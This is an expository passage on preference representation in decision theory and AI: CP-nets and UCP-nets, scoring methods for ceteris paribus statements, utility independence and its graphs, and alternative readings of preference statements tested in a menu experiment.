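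As printed, the quick test is slightly wrong in two ways. It allows the two sides to be equal, so it would accept 2 points for meat. Meat and fish would then tie whenever the soup was vegetable, although the diner strictly prefers meat. The test also does not check differences between rows. If both wines get 10 extra points with vegetable soup, red scores 11 and white 10. The gaps within each row stay the same, and every feature still passes. But meat with vegetable soup and red wine now scores 14, while the same meal with fish soup scores 5, which reverses the preference for fish soup.

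We can repair both faults by requiring the gap to be strictly larger and setting the lowest entry in every row to 0. A change in the parent then cannot lower a child's term by more than the largest gap in the child's table.

Numbers that fail the test may still represent the preferences correctly. Suppose beef is worth 5 points, lamb 4.5 and fish 0, and the right wine, which is red with either meat and white with fish, is worth 1. The main course fails the test because beef is worth only half a point more than lamb, which is less than the 1 point for the wine. But replacing lamb with beef never changes the points for the wine, so beef still scores higher than lamb when the wine stays the same.

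### What implies what

Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2012), in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences*, first published in 2004, prove that suitable numbers exist for every acyclic CP-net. We can find these numbers by working from the bottom of the net upwards. In each row of a feature's table, we give the worst value 0 points, the next w points, the next 2w, and so on, where w is larger than the sum of the highest entry in each child's table. Since the net has no cycles, we always reach the children before the parent. If a row leaves some values unranked, we first complete it in any way consistent with what the speaker said.

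With two-valued features we can take w to be 1 plus the sum of the children's weights, which gives the wine 1, the soup 2 and the main course 3. This weight equals the number of directed paths that start at the feature, counting the feature itself as a path. It is also the maximum number of times the feature needs to change in a sequence of flips. The weights can therefore become large, but they stay manageable. In ten diamonds joined end to end, the top feature's weight is 4,093, which has only four digits.

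Comparing two outcomes by their totals takes one addition per feature, but it does not replace the search for a sequence of flips. A higher total for o than for o′ shows only that o may be ranked above o′, because other numbers that satisfy the same net might reverse the totals. For example, the totals reverse when meat gets 2.5 points instead of 3.5.

The theorem guarantees a sum for at least one of the orders that satisfy a net, but other orders that satisfy it may have none. If the net has no arrows, each group is a single feature and the sum is an ordinary additive one. The camper whose trade-off between sleeping bag and stove depends on the pan satisfies such a net but has no additive value function. Brafman and colleagues describe the features of a net without arrows as mutually preferentially independent, but such a net implies only that each single feature is independent of the others.

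A sum over these groups also does not guarantee the independencies in the net. The dinner with meat at 1 point is a counterexample. The sum guarantees only the weaker condition that the ranking of X's values can depend only on X's parents, its children, and its children's other parents, because a change in X affects only its own term and its children's. If X has no children, as with the wine, the ranking can depend only on X's parents, which is the independence that the net requires.

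Boutilier and colleagues give an extreme case with two features, adapted here to a dinner. Meat with red wine scores 9, fish with white 8, fish with red 2, and meat with white 1. The diner wants the wine and the main course to match. These preferences fit no acyclic CP-net and therefore no UCP-net, although one group containing both features represents them easily. They note that merging features can in principle fit any value function into a UCP-net, but in the worst case the merged feature has as many values as there are outcomes.

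Losing the independencies makes the best outcome harder to find. Suppose meat adds 1 point, fish soup with meat adds 2, vegetable soup with fish adds 4, and the right wine adds 1. The forward sweep chooses the best main course first and ends with meat, fish soup and white wine, which scores 4. Fish with vegetable soup and red wine scores 5. A reliable method is to find the best main course and the best wine for each soup, then compare the totals. Fish soup gives at most 3 + 1 points and vegetable soup at most 4 + 1, so vegetable soup is better.

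This works because no group contains both the main course and the wine. When the groups overlap in loops, we may have to list combinations of several features at once, and the amount of work depends heavily on the pattern of the loops and the order in which we handle the features. In a UCP-net, the sweep is always enough.

### Solving for the numbers

Brafman and colleagues wanted a system that turns a traveller's remarks into a value function and uses it to sort flights. Their method treats every table entry as an unknown and solves for them by linear programming, which can also find the numbers for the buyer's upgrades. The number of inequalities stays manageable if no feature has many neighbours in the net.

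For the dinner, let m, s and w be the points for meat, the right soup and the right wine. The inequalities are m > s, s > w and w > 0, and the program might return m = 3.5, s = 2 and w = 1. If the diner then picks fish with vegetable soup and red wine over meat with vegetable soup and white wine, that choice adds the inequality s + w > m, and the program might then return m = 2.5, s = 2 and w = 1.

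Statements that one feature is more important than another add inequalities. Brafman and colleagues prove that unconditional importance statements need no larger groups, provided that the net is still acyclic when we include arrows for importance. Conditional importance statements may need larger groups. For the smoker, whether a stop matters more than business class depends on the airline, so the points for both must be allowed to depend on the airline as well as the departure time. A sum whose groups include these extra features always exists if the net is acyclic in a suitable sense.

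Brafman and colleagues tested the method with simulated travellers choosing among real flights between New York and Boston. The system showed ten flights at a time, and the traveller picked the best. Each choice gave nine new inequalities, which the system used to sort the flights again. The traveller's favourite flight was at the top immediately in 73% of cases and within three rounds in 89%. When the travellers gave only partial information about their preferences, the system still succeeded within three rounds in 76% of cases. An ordinary additive value function needed many more rounds.

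The test favoured the method, because the simulated travellers had value functions with exactly the groups that the method assumes, and real travellers might not. *Graphically structured value-function compilation* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2008) shows that a compact sum may no longer exist once somebody also compares outcomes directly, as a traveller does by picking a favourite from a list. For example, a sum with one term per item fits the camper's statements that each item is worth having. If the camper adds that the bag is better than the stove when there is no pan but worse when there is one, the statements are still consistent, but no such sum fits them, and the program has to use larger groups.

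### Numbers from any set of ceteris paribus statements

CP-nets and statements about importance cover only some of the preferences that people state. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) starts from statements of the form "p is better than q" about two-valued features, interpreted using the rule of Doyle, Shoham and Wellman.

They first translate each statement into patterns. Suppose the features are whether a camper has a tent, a pan, a stove and a lamp, in that order. "A lamp is better than a stove" becomes

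∗∗01 ≻ ∗∗10.

A star means that the feature can have either value but must have the same value on both sides, so the pattern stands for four comparisons. More complicated statements need several patterns, and some of these may surprise the speaker. "A pan without a lamp is better than a stove" gives three:

- ∗100 ≻ ∗010
- ∗100 ≻ ∗011
- ∗100 ≻ ∗111

Under the last pattern, a pan alone is better than a pan, a stove and a lamp together. The rucksack with all three meets the condition "stove" and fails the condition "pan without a lamp", so the rule covers it, although few campers would have had that case in mind.

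The patterns define a graph with a node for each combination of the features that the statements mention. An arrow leads from one combination to another if some pattern ranks the first above the second. The graph resembles the graph of improving flips, but its arrows point from better to worse and can change several features at once. If the statements are consistent, the graph has no loops, and we can read a score for each combination directly from it. McGeachie and Doyle describe four ways to do this and illustrate them with seven outcomes, A to G. The statements entail only that A is better than B, that C is better than D, and that D is better than both E and F. They don't compare G with any other outcome.

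| Outcome | Longest path down | Number of outcomes below | Longest path in the graph minus longest path leading here | Place in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The last column comes from listing the outcomes so that every arrow points down the list and counting from the bottom. Many such lists are possible.

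Both scores agree with the preference statements. If a path leads from C to D, joining it to any path down from D gives a longer path down from C, so the longest path from C is longer than the longest path from D. C also has more outcomes below it than D does, because everything below D is also below C, and so is D itself.

For the dinner, the longest paths down are 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same numbers as the totals in the points table. Counting the dinners below each one gives 7, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. These counts represent the same order, but they do not split into terms for the three groups. With vegetable soup, changing the wine from white to red adds 2 if the main course is meat (from 3 to 5) and 1 if it is fish (from 2 to 3), while in a sum over the groups the gain would depend only on the soup. So preferences can have such a sum even if a particular set of scores for them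 does not split up this way.

### The cost, and how independence reduces it

The graph can be enormous even when there are few statements. McGeachie and Doyle show this with four statements about four features:

- ∗∗∗1 ≻ ∗∗∗0
- ∗∗10 ≻ ∗∗01
- ∗100 ≻ ∗011
- 1000 ≻ 0111

If we read the combinations as binary numbers, each statement ranks some numbers n directly above n − 1. Together, the statements form a single chain of 15 arrows from 1111 to 0000. Twenty statements of this kind about twenty features form a chain of 1,048,575 arrows, and a program has to follow all of them to compute the score of the best outcome.

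But the order in this example is lexicographic, so the four weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 can represent it. McGeachie and Doyle likewise attribute the amount of computation to the method of counting paths. They left open how much computation the best possible method would need to find a value function.

In *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002), McGeachie and Doyle reduce the computation by dividing the features into blocks. They start with each feature in its own block and look for pairs of statements in which a preference over one feature reverses when another feature changes. For example, someone may prefer to leave the umbrella at home when it is sunny and take it when it is not, so the umbrella and the weather go into the same block. Once no reversals remain between blocks, the program builds a separate graph for each block, scores the combinations in it, and adds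 the scores with a weight for each block. If twenty features fall into five blocks of four, the five graphs have 80 nodes, while a single graph would have more than a million.

Statements that concern more than one block can conflict within a block. Suppose each item has its own block, and the camper says a stove is better than a pan and a lamp is better than a stove. Within the stove's block, the first statement favours having a stove and the second favours not having one, so the program has to ignore one of them in that block. It uses a standard solver for logical constraints to decide which statements to ignore in which blocks, so that no block contains a loop and every statement still counts in at least one block. It then solves linear inequalities to look for weights that make the total respect every statement.

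If the program ignores the comparison with the lamp in the stove's block, it gives 1 point for having a stove, 1 for having a lamp, and 1 for *not* having a pan. It then has to give the lamp more weight than the stove, so it might choose 2 for the lamp and keep 1 for each of the others. These weights satisfy both statements, but they rank a rucksack without a pan above the same rucksack with one. The camper never said that pans were undesirable; the program inferred it from a comparison in which the better rucksack happened to have no pan. If the camper adds that a pan is better than no pan, weights of 1 for the pan, 2 for the stove and 3 for the lamp satisfy all three statements.

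The method treats blocks as independent unless a pair of statements provides evidence against this. McGeachie (2005), in *Recompiling Utility Functions in a Changing World*, acknowledges that the check can miss dependencies that follow only from several statements together, but expects later steps to correct the errors.

Even when the blocks are independent, the linear inequalities may have no solution. The buyer's four comparisons between sets of upgrades, for example, contain no reversal, yet no weights satisfy them. In such cases, McGeachie and Doyle merge some of the blocks and try again, or go back to the graph of all the features. The graph always works when the statements are consistent, but using it loses the method's advantage in speed.

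### What is arbitrary in the numbers

As McGeachie points out, only the order of the finished scores has meaning, as with any ordinary value function. Here, though, the speaker's statements determine only part of that order, and the program sets the rest.

Outcome G shows this most clearly. Two of the four methods put it at the bottom with several others, and another puts it in a three-way tie at the top. A shop that sorted its products by the longest path down would rank any product its customer had not mentioned low, and a shop that used the third method would rank it high. The methods also disagree about outcomes A and C. C scores higher by the longest path down, the two tie by the third method, and A comes first in the list. McGeachie (2002), in a master's thesis also titled *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, describes such a method's ranking of unrelated outcomes as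 "somewhat arbitrary".

A new statement can also change the scores of outcomes it does not concern. Suppose the speaker adds that G is better than C. Under the third method, the longest path in the graph now has three arrows, so A's score rises from 2 to 3, while C's stays at 2. A used to tie with C and now scores higher, although the speaker still hasn't said anything that connects the two. McGeachie notes that adding a preference currently requires rebuilding the value function, which can take a lot of computation.

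In a sum over overlapping groups, the division of points between the tables is also arbitrary. We can add 10 points to both wines in the row for vegetable soup and subtract 10 points from vegetable soup in both rows of the soup's table without changing any dinner's total. An analyst who read only the soup's table would then conclude that fish soup is the better soup with fish, although the totals still favour vegetable soup.

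People may still want to use the size of the numbers, especially when the preference statements don't settle a choice. Boutilier and colleagues propose a procedure for UCP-nets whose weights are only partly known. For each option, the program calculates the most the user could lose by choosing it under any weights that are still possible. It recommends the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. If that loss is too large, the program asks the user the question expected to reduce it the most.

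We can apply this to the waiter who has only two set menus left, meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine. Suppose the right soup is worth 2 points and the right wine 1, and the waiter knows only that meat is worth between 2 and 5 points. The fish menu scores 3. Recommending the meat menu loses the diner at most 1 point, while recommending the fish menu could lose 2, so the procedure favours the meat menu. If the upper limit for meat were 3.5, recommending the fish menu would lose at most half a point, and the procedure would favour the fish menu.

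The limits matter this much because the diner's statements don't provide any. Boutilier and colleagues suggest starting with very loose limits, which are easy to obtain, and tightening them by asking more questions. That is reasonable if the points measure something the diner can judge, as Boutilier and colleagues intend their utilities to do. If the points come only from ceteris paribus statements, a loss of 2 is not twice as bad as a loss of 1, and the waiter would do better to ask which of the two menus the diner prefers.

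## Preferences between lotteries

Suppose the diner who has settled on meat must order the wine before the kitchen decides which soup to serve, and each soup is equally likely. White wine leads to the best of the four dinners if the soup is fish and to the worst if it is vegetable. Red wine leads to the second or third best. The diner's ranking of the four dinners doesn't determine which wine to order.

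We can see this by averaging the numbers in three value functions that represent the same ranking of the four dinners. With 4, 3, 2 and 1, both wines average 2.5. With 100, 9, 8 and 0, white averages 50 and red 8.5. With 100, 99, 98 and 0, white averages 50 and red 98.5. Even a 90% chance of fish soup doesn't give white the higher average in every case, because with the last set red averages 98.9 and white 90.

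### What a utility function adds

A *lottery* gives each outcome a probability. A *utility function* u is a function whose average, weighted by these probabilities, ranks lotteries. The person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o),

where both sums run over all the outcomes. Each side is the *expected utility* of a lottery. Such a function exists if the person's ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which is better.

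A sure outcome is a lottery with only one possible result, so every utility function is also a value function. The reverse is not true, because only a change of the form a·u + b, with a positive, preserves the ranking of all lotteries. Since a and b can be chosen freely within that limit, an interviewer can give the worst dinner 0 and the best 1. The interviewer then asks, for each other dinner, what chance of getting the best dinner instead of the worst would be as good as having that dinner for certain. For fish soup with red wine, the answer is 9% for a diner with the utilities 100, 9, 8 and 0, and 99% for one with 100, 99, 98 and 0.

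Even with the scale we built from the job seeker's trade-offs, we can't predict her answers to such questions. Salaries of £30,000, £32,000 and £34,500 scored 0, 1 and 2, because each rise made up for the same five days of holiday. She may well prefer a certain £32,000 to an even chance of £30,000 or £34,500, although she would be indifferent between them if those scores were utilities. Her utility function must be an increasing function of her value function, but her trade-offs don't determine which one.

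### Utility independence

Ralph Keeney introduced a form of independence for gambles in 1971, in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. Divide the features into two sets, X and Y. X is *utility independent* of Y if the person ranks lotteries over the assignments to X in the same order whatever fixed value Y takes. This is equivalent to the existence of a utility function of the form

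u(x, y) = f(y) + g(y)h(x), with g(y) always positive.

This holds because fixing Y at y and then at y′ gives two utility functions over X that rank lotteries in the same order. One must therefore be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple and the constant may depend on y, which gives g and f. Conversely, if u has this form, changing y only rescales and shifts the utilities of the assignments to X, so the ranking of lotteries over X stays the same.

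Utility independence implies preferential independence, since sure outcomes are lotteries. Engel and Wellman (2008) point out in *CUI Networks* that the two conditions are equivalent for a single feature with two values. A lottery over two values is better whenever it gives the preferred value a higher probability. With three values, knowing how the person ranks the values is not enough to settle every preference between lotteries. Engel and Wellman give these utilities for a person's health, wealth and place of residence.

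| | City, top fitness | City, good health | City, sick | Country, top fitness | Country, good health | Country, sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rich | 12 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| middle income | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| poor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Better health is preferable whatever the person's wealth and home, so health is preferentially independent of the other two features. But it is not utility independent of wealth. In the city, an even chance of top fitness or sickness is worth 8.5 to a rich person, more than the 8 for certain good health, while to a poor person both are worth 2.

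### Additive independence

X and Y are *additively independent* if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same probabilities for X and the same probabilities for Y. The person then does not care which values of X occur with which values of Y.

The gardener who ranks rectangular gardens by area shows how strong this condition is. Suppose the length x and the width y can each be 1 or 2, in units of ten metres, and the gardener's utility is the area xy. The additive value function log x + log y represents the ranking of the four gardens. Now compare an even chance of (2, 2) or (1, 1) with an even chance of (2, 1) or (1, 2). Both lotteries give an even chance of each length and of each width, but the first has an expected utility of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the second has an expected utility of (2 + 2)/2 = 2, so length and width are not additively independent.

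Additive independence holds exactly when the utility function itself is a sum, u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y). If the person is indifferent between even-chance gambles like the gardener's, then

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

for all values. Fixing x₀ and y₀ and moving one term across gives a sum of a function of x and a function of y. Conversely, the expected value of a sum depends only on the probabilities of x and the probabilities of y.

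The conditions in the table run from weakest to strongest.

| X is … of Y | The person's preferences | Form of the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| preferentially independent | the ranking of sure values of X does not depend on y | F(h(x), y), with F increasing in h(x) |
| utility independent | the ranking of lotteries over X does not depend on y | f(y) + g(y)h(x), with g(y) positive |
| additively independent | only the separate probabilities of X and Y matter | f(y) + h(x) |

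Each form is a special case of the one above it. Of the three, only additive independence is always mutual.

### Sums and products

In the gardener example, length and width are each utility independent of the other, because doubling the width just doubles the utility of every length. Keeney's main result is that if every set of features is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum of terms or a constant plus or minus a product of positive terms, with one term for each feature.

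The proof for two features is short. Choose reference values x₀ and y₀, set u(x₀, y₀) = 0, and write a(x) for u(x, y₀) and b(y) for u(x₀, y). Utility independence in each direction gives

u(x, y) = b(y) + g(y)a(x) and u(x, y) = a(x) + h(x)b(y).

Setting these equal and rearranging gives a(x)(g(y) − 1) = b(y)(h(x) − 1). Dividing by a(x)b(y) leaves a function of y alone on one side and a function of x alone on the other, so both must equal some constant k. Hence g(y) = 1 + k·b(y), and

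u(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + k·a(x)b(y).

If k = 0, the formula u = a + b + kab is a sum. Otherwise, multiplying both sides by k, adding 1 and factorising gives 1 + ku = (1 + ka)(1 + kb). With more features, the same argument gives one factor for each feature, with the same k in every factor.

Three gardeners who rank the four gardens in the same order can differ in k. The table uses logarithms to base 2.

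| | u = xy | u = log x + log y | u = −1/(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | −0.25 |
| (2, 1) or (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| even chance of (2, 2) or (1, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | −0.625 |
| even chance of (2, 1) or (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| k, taking (1, 1) as the reference | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The gardener with positive k prefers the lottery in which the good values occur together, and the gardener with negative k prefers the one that guarantees at least one good value. Only the sign of k matters, because its size changes with the units of u.

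Taking logarithms of the product turns it back into a sum, so a person whose features are all mutually utility independent has an additive value function. Their utility function is either that value function or an exponential function of it. If the job seeker meets this condition, her answer to one question about a gamble determines her preferences between all other gambles. For example, if she finds £32,000 for sure as good as a two-thirds chance of £34,500 and a one-third chance of £30,000, each step up her scale must add half as much utility as the one before. The four salaries then have utilities of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

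Checking whether she meets the condition is harder. Bacchus and Grove note that n well-chosen independence judgements are enough for n features, but that judging each single feature to be utility independent of the rest is not. Those n single-feature judgements guarantee only a *multilinear* function, which may need a separate constant for every group of features. All three single-feature judgements hold for the camper who wants each item whatever else is in the rucksack. With the utility of the empty rucksack set at 0, seven constants can then fit any utilities for the other seven rucksacks.

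Engel and Wellman use a shortcut from Keeney and Raiffa that replaces most questions about gambles with questions about trade-offs. Suppose the job seeker's trade-offs between salary and holiday do not depend on her journey, and her attitude to salary gambles does not depend on holiday or journey. We can replace any package of salary and holiday with an equally good one that has 20 days' holiday and some salary, and that salary is the same for every journey. Every gamble over packages then becomes a gamble over salaries, so salary and holiday together are utility independent of the journey.

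When the condition fails, an analyst may still use one of these formulas as an approximation, a use that Keeney also discusses.

### Conditional additive independence and its graph

Additive independence is too strong for the diner, whose wine has to suit the soup. But the diner may not care how the main course and the wine go together once the soup is fixed. X and Y are *conditionally additively independent* given Z, where the three sets contain all the features, if for each fixed value of Z the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give X the same probabilities and Y the same probabilities. The utility function then has the form

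u(x, y, z) = f(x, z) + g(y, z).

Suppose the diner's points, 3 for meat, 2 for the right soup and 1 for the right wine, are utilities. With fish soup, an even chance of meat with white (6) or fish with red (0) has an expected utility of 3, and so does an even chance of meat with red (5) or fish with white (1). The two gambles also have equal expected utility with vegetable soup.

Bacchus and Grove prove that an undirected graph can exactly represent all the conditional additive independencies of a utility function. The graph links two features if the person ever cares how their values are combined when all the other features are fixed. X and Y are then conditionally additively independent given Z exactly when every path between them passes through Z.

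They derive this from general conditions for such graphs, but a direct argument also works. If no link joins a feature in X to a feature in Y, the gain in utility from changing one does not depend on the other. So if there are no links between X and Y at all, we can change the features in Y one at a time without affecting the gain from changing any feature in X. The gain from changing all of X is a total of such single gains, so it does not depend on Y, and the utility function is a sum of the required form. If a feature in X is linked to one in Y, some pair of even-chance gambles shows that the combination of their values matters, so independence fails.

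Undirected graphs cannot always represent probabilistic independence exactly. They cannot in general represent preferential independence exactly either, because X can be preferentially independent of Y when Y is not preferentially independent of X, and an undirected link cannot show that difference.

The graph also shows that utility is a sum with one term for each *maximal clique*. A maximal clique is a group of features that are all linked to one another and that no other feature can join. The diner's graph links soup to both main course and wine, so its maximal cliques are {main course, soup} and {soup, wine}. For a chain of 20 two-valued features, the expected utility of a lottery depends only on the probabilities of the 19 neighbouring pairs, so a program need not consider a million outcomes separately. A product doesn't have this advantage, since its expected value depends on how all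 the features vary together.

The graph does not show the structure of some simple sums. If u(x, y, z) = f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), all three features may be linked, so the only clique contains all of them. For such cases Bacchus and Grove define *generalised additive independence*, in which the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same probabilities on each of several overlapping groups of features. They prove that this holds exactly when utility is a sum of functions, one for each group, which gives the sums in the previous section a meaning in terms of preferences.

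The condition is hard to judge, though. Suppose a camper compares two lotteries over a bag, a stove and a pan, each with four equally likely outcomes. The first gives either nothing or one of the three possible pairs of items. The second gives either a single item or all three. For every pair of items, both lotteries give each combination of having or lacking them a chance of one in four. A camper whose utility is a sum over pairs must therefore be indifferent between the lotteries, and few people could confirm by introspection that they are. Bacchus and Grove themselves think it unreasonable to look for such independence directly.

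### Networks based on utility independence

Conditional additive independence rules out any interaction between X and Y once Z is fixed. Engel and Wellman's networks use a weaker condition. Y is *conditionally utility independent* of X given Z if the ranking of lotteries over Y, with X and Z fixed, may depend on z but not on x. The utility function is then

u(x, y, z) = f(x, z) + g(x, z)u(x₀, y, z), with g always positive,

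where x₀ is a reference value.

In the table of health, wealth and home, wealth is conditionally utility independent of home given health. For a person at top fitness, we get the country column from the city column by multiplying by 2/3 and adding 2. For good health we multiply by 3/4, and for sickness we subtract 1. Six scaling numbers can therefore replace the nine country utilities. But home is not independent of wealth. At top fitness, a rich person prefers the city (12 to 10) and a poor one prefers the country (4 to 3). This reversal means that wealth and home cannot be conditionally additively independent given health.

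To build a network, the analyst finds, for each feature, a set of others that makes all the remaining features conditionally utility independent of it. These sets determine an acyclic graph, here wealth → health → home. The analyst then takes a feature with no children, fixes it at a reference value, records the f and g that convert utilities at that value to utilities at its other values, and repeats with the remaining features. Each feature needs two tables, which cover only that feature and its parents.

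The arrows differ from those in a CP-net, where wealth would have to be a parent of home because it can reverse the preference between city and country.

Engel and Wellman's main example is a firm choosing purchasing software with nine features. If each feature has five grades, a full utility table has almost two million entries. Six of the features all complement or substitute for one another, so any sum based on conditional additive independence needs a term covering all six, with 15,625 entries. Their network has at most three parents per feature, so its largest tables have 625 entries. This reduction depends on judgements about the firm's preferences, for example that its risk attitude towards one kind of bidding does not vary with three other features. Engel and Wellman based these judgements on what the software does, and a real buyer might disagree with them.

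*Expected Utility Networks* (2013), which La Mura and Shoham first published in 1999, uses a symmetric condition instead. Two features are independent if changing one from its reference value multiplies utility by a factor that does not depend on the other. The gardener's utility u = xy satisfies this, since doubling the length always doubles the utility. But if we add 1 to every utility, the factor becomes 3/2 for narrow gardens and 5/3 for wide ones, although the preferences are the same. The condition therefore requires a fixed zero point for utility as well as a ranking of lotteries.

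### What ceteris paribus statements imply about gambles

A set of ceteris paribus statements implies a preference for one lottery over another if every utility function that fits the statements gives the first a higher expected utility. The simplest case is a choice that improves every possible result. If the soup is certain to be fish but the main course is undecided, the diner should order white wine, because white is better than red whichever main course arrives. The chances of meat and fish don't matter as long as the wine order doesn't affect them. If the kitchen served fish more often to guests who ordered white, the diner might do better with red.

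A set of outcomes is *closed upwards* if, for each outcome in it, the set also contains every outcome that the statements entail is better. In general, one lottery is at least as good as another for every utility function that fits the statements if and only if it gives every such set at least as high a probability.

To prove this, we list the levels of utility from lowest to highest. Expected utility is the lowest level plus, for each step up, the size of the step times the probability of getting at least that far. The set of outcomes at or above any level is closed upwards, so a lottery that passes the test is at least as likely to reach each level, and its expected utility is at least as high. If a lottery fails the test for some set, we can choose utilities close to 1 inside the set and close to 0 outside it, with small differences that respect the statements. The other lottery then has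 the higher expected utility.

The test can succeed even if the better lottery sometimes has the worse result. Suppose one coin toss gives the diner the third-best dinner on heads and the best on tails, and another gives the second-best on heads and the worst on tails. The first toss gives a worse dinner on heads, but for every place in the ranking, it gives at least as good a chance of a dinner at that place or higher, so the diner should prefer it.

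Suppose we know only that a longer garden is better and a wider garden is better, all else being equal. An even chance of (2, 2) or (1, 1) gives a higher probability of the best garden, while an even chance of (2, 1) or (1, 2) gives a higher probability of avoiding the worst. The test therefore doesn't rank the two lotteries, which is the right result because the three gardeners disagree about which is better.

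Probabilities also make "all else being equal" ambiguous. A lottery with a 50% chance of (2, 1), a 40% chance of (1, 2) and a 10% chance of (2, 2) gives a 60% chance of a long garden and a 50% chance of a wide one. An even chance of (2, 2) or (1, 1) gives a 50% chance of each. The gardener with u = xy prefers the even chance, which has an expected utility of 2.5 rather than 2.2, even though it gives a lower chance of a long garden and the same chance of a wide one. A preference for longer gardens covers this comparison only if "all else" means the overall chance of each width, and that reading requires additive independence. On the ordinary reading, the width has to be the same in each possible result.

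People can also make ceteris paribus statements about gambles, such as "I would rather have a certain £32,000 than an even chance of £30,000 or £34,500, all else being equal". As Bacchus and Grove observe, utility independence allows such statements to hold. If the job seeker would take the gamble when the job came with a free flat, her statement is false, even though she always prefers a higher salary.

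An analyst who wants more than the test provides therefore needs independence judgements about gambles. According to McGeachie and Doyle, methods such as the one in Bacchus and Grove's *Utility Independence in a Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996) assume these judgements in advance or ask the person for them. McGeachie and Doyle's own program relies on what they call utility independence, but they define it by comparing only sure outcomes, so it is preferential independence.

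This matters because the scores are meant for computing the expected utilities of actions. A program that averaged them would rank lotteries correctly wherever the test settles the comparison. In all other cases, its attitude to risk would depend arbitrarily on the scoring method.

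## Other readings of a preference statement, and evidence from people

CP-nets, improving flips and the scores built from them depend on the ceteris paribus reading of preference statements. But someone who says "I prefer fish to meat" may mean something stronger or weaker. Kaci (2012) compares five readings in *A Postulate-Based Analysis of Comparative Preference Statements*, using menus that combine fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or ice cream. The eight possible menus can be strictly ranked in 40,320 ways, and the last column shows how many of these rankings fit each reading.

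| Reading | What "I prefer fish to meat" requires | Rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| strong | every fish menu is better than every meat menu | 576 (1.4%) |
| ceteris paribus | each fish menu is better than the meat menu with the same wine and dessert | 2,520 (6.3%) |
| optimistic | some fish menu is better than every meat menu | 20,160 (50%) |
| pessimistic | some meat menu is worse than every fish menu | 20,160 (50%) |
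| opportunistic | some fish menu is better than some meat menu | 39,744 (98.6%) |

The strong reading is the simplest rule again, which leaves only three levels of outcomes when someone states several preferences. But it suits some speakers. In *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, da Silva Neves and Kaci (2009) point out that the ceteris paribus reading does not rank fish with cake against meat with ice cream. A diner who never eats meat would choose any fish menu over any meat menu, and would mean this when stating a preference for fish.

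The optimistic reading requires only that the diner's favourite menu includes fish. If the favourite is fish with white wine and cake, the other three fish menus can be the three worst of the eight. The pessimistic reading requires only that the least favourite menu includes meat, so the other three meat menus can be the three best of the eight.

A ranking that fits the strong reading also fits the ceteris paribus reading, which compares fewer pairs. A ranking that fits the ceteris paribus reading also fits the optimistic and pessimistic readings. Replacing the meat with fish in the best meat menu gives a better menu, so the best fish menu is better than the best meat menu. Replacing the fish with meat in the worst fish menu gives a worse menu, so the worst meat menu is worse than the worst fish menu.

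### Room for exceptions

In Kaci's example, a diner prefers fish to meat, but prefers meat to fish when the wine is red. The two statements contradict each other under the ceteris paribus reading, because the first implies that fish with red wine is better than meat with red wine, and the second implies the opposite. Most listeners would take the second statement as an exception to the first.

On the optimistic reading, the statements are compatible. We can leave dessert aside, since it makes no difference here. The usual method, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with defaults, puts each menu as high as the statements allow:

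1. Fish with white wine goes first, because it is the only menu that is not on the losing side of either statement.
2. The general preference for fish now holds, since a fish menu is above every meat menu, so we can set that statement aside. Neither meat menu is on the losing side of the remaining statement, and both go second.
3. Fish with red wine goes last.

The pessimistic method works from the bottom and puts each menu as low as it can. It gives the order meat with red wine ≻ both fish menus ≻ meat with white wine, which is strange for someone who generally prefers fish. Kaci says nobody knows which of the weaker readings to use for preferences with exceptions.

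The optimistic method's answers depend heavily on its default. Read optimistically, "I prefer fish to meat" does not determine the order of any two of the eight menus, because any fish menu may be worse than any meat menu as long as another fish menu is the favourite. Before the diner mentions the exception, the method ranks fish with red wine above meat with white wine. Afterwards it reverses that ranking, although the exception was only about choices between menus with red wine.

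The ceteris paribus reading can also handle exceptions if we add a rule for which statements take priority. Kaci describes a proposal by Tan and Pearl that applies the most specific statements first and uses a general one only where it does not contradict them. In a meal example, meat is then better with red wine and fish is better with white, and the method leaves the other comparisons open.

### An experiment with menus

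da Silva Neves and Kaci wanted to know which reading fits people best. They gave a booklet to thirty first-year psychology students in Toulouse, who imagined themselves in a restaurant and ranked the eight menus. The students then made 31 comparisons, which covered all 28 pairs of menus and three pairs of single values, such as white or red wine.

The researchers used each student's answers to work out which of 18 general statements, such as "meat over fish" or "with red wine, meat over fish", fitted that student's preferences between menus. Each student ended up with three to seven statements. The researchers then used each reading to turn the statements back into a ranking, and compared it with the student's own.

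| | Ceteris paribus | Strong | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| students whose statements were contradictory | 36.6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| mean distance of the student's favourite menu from the top | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| mean distance between the two rankings, over all menus | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 |

Smaller numbers are better in every row. da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are psychologically more plausible than the other two. The data don't support this very well.

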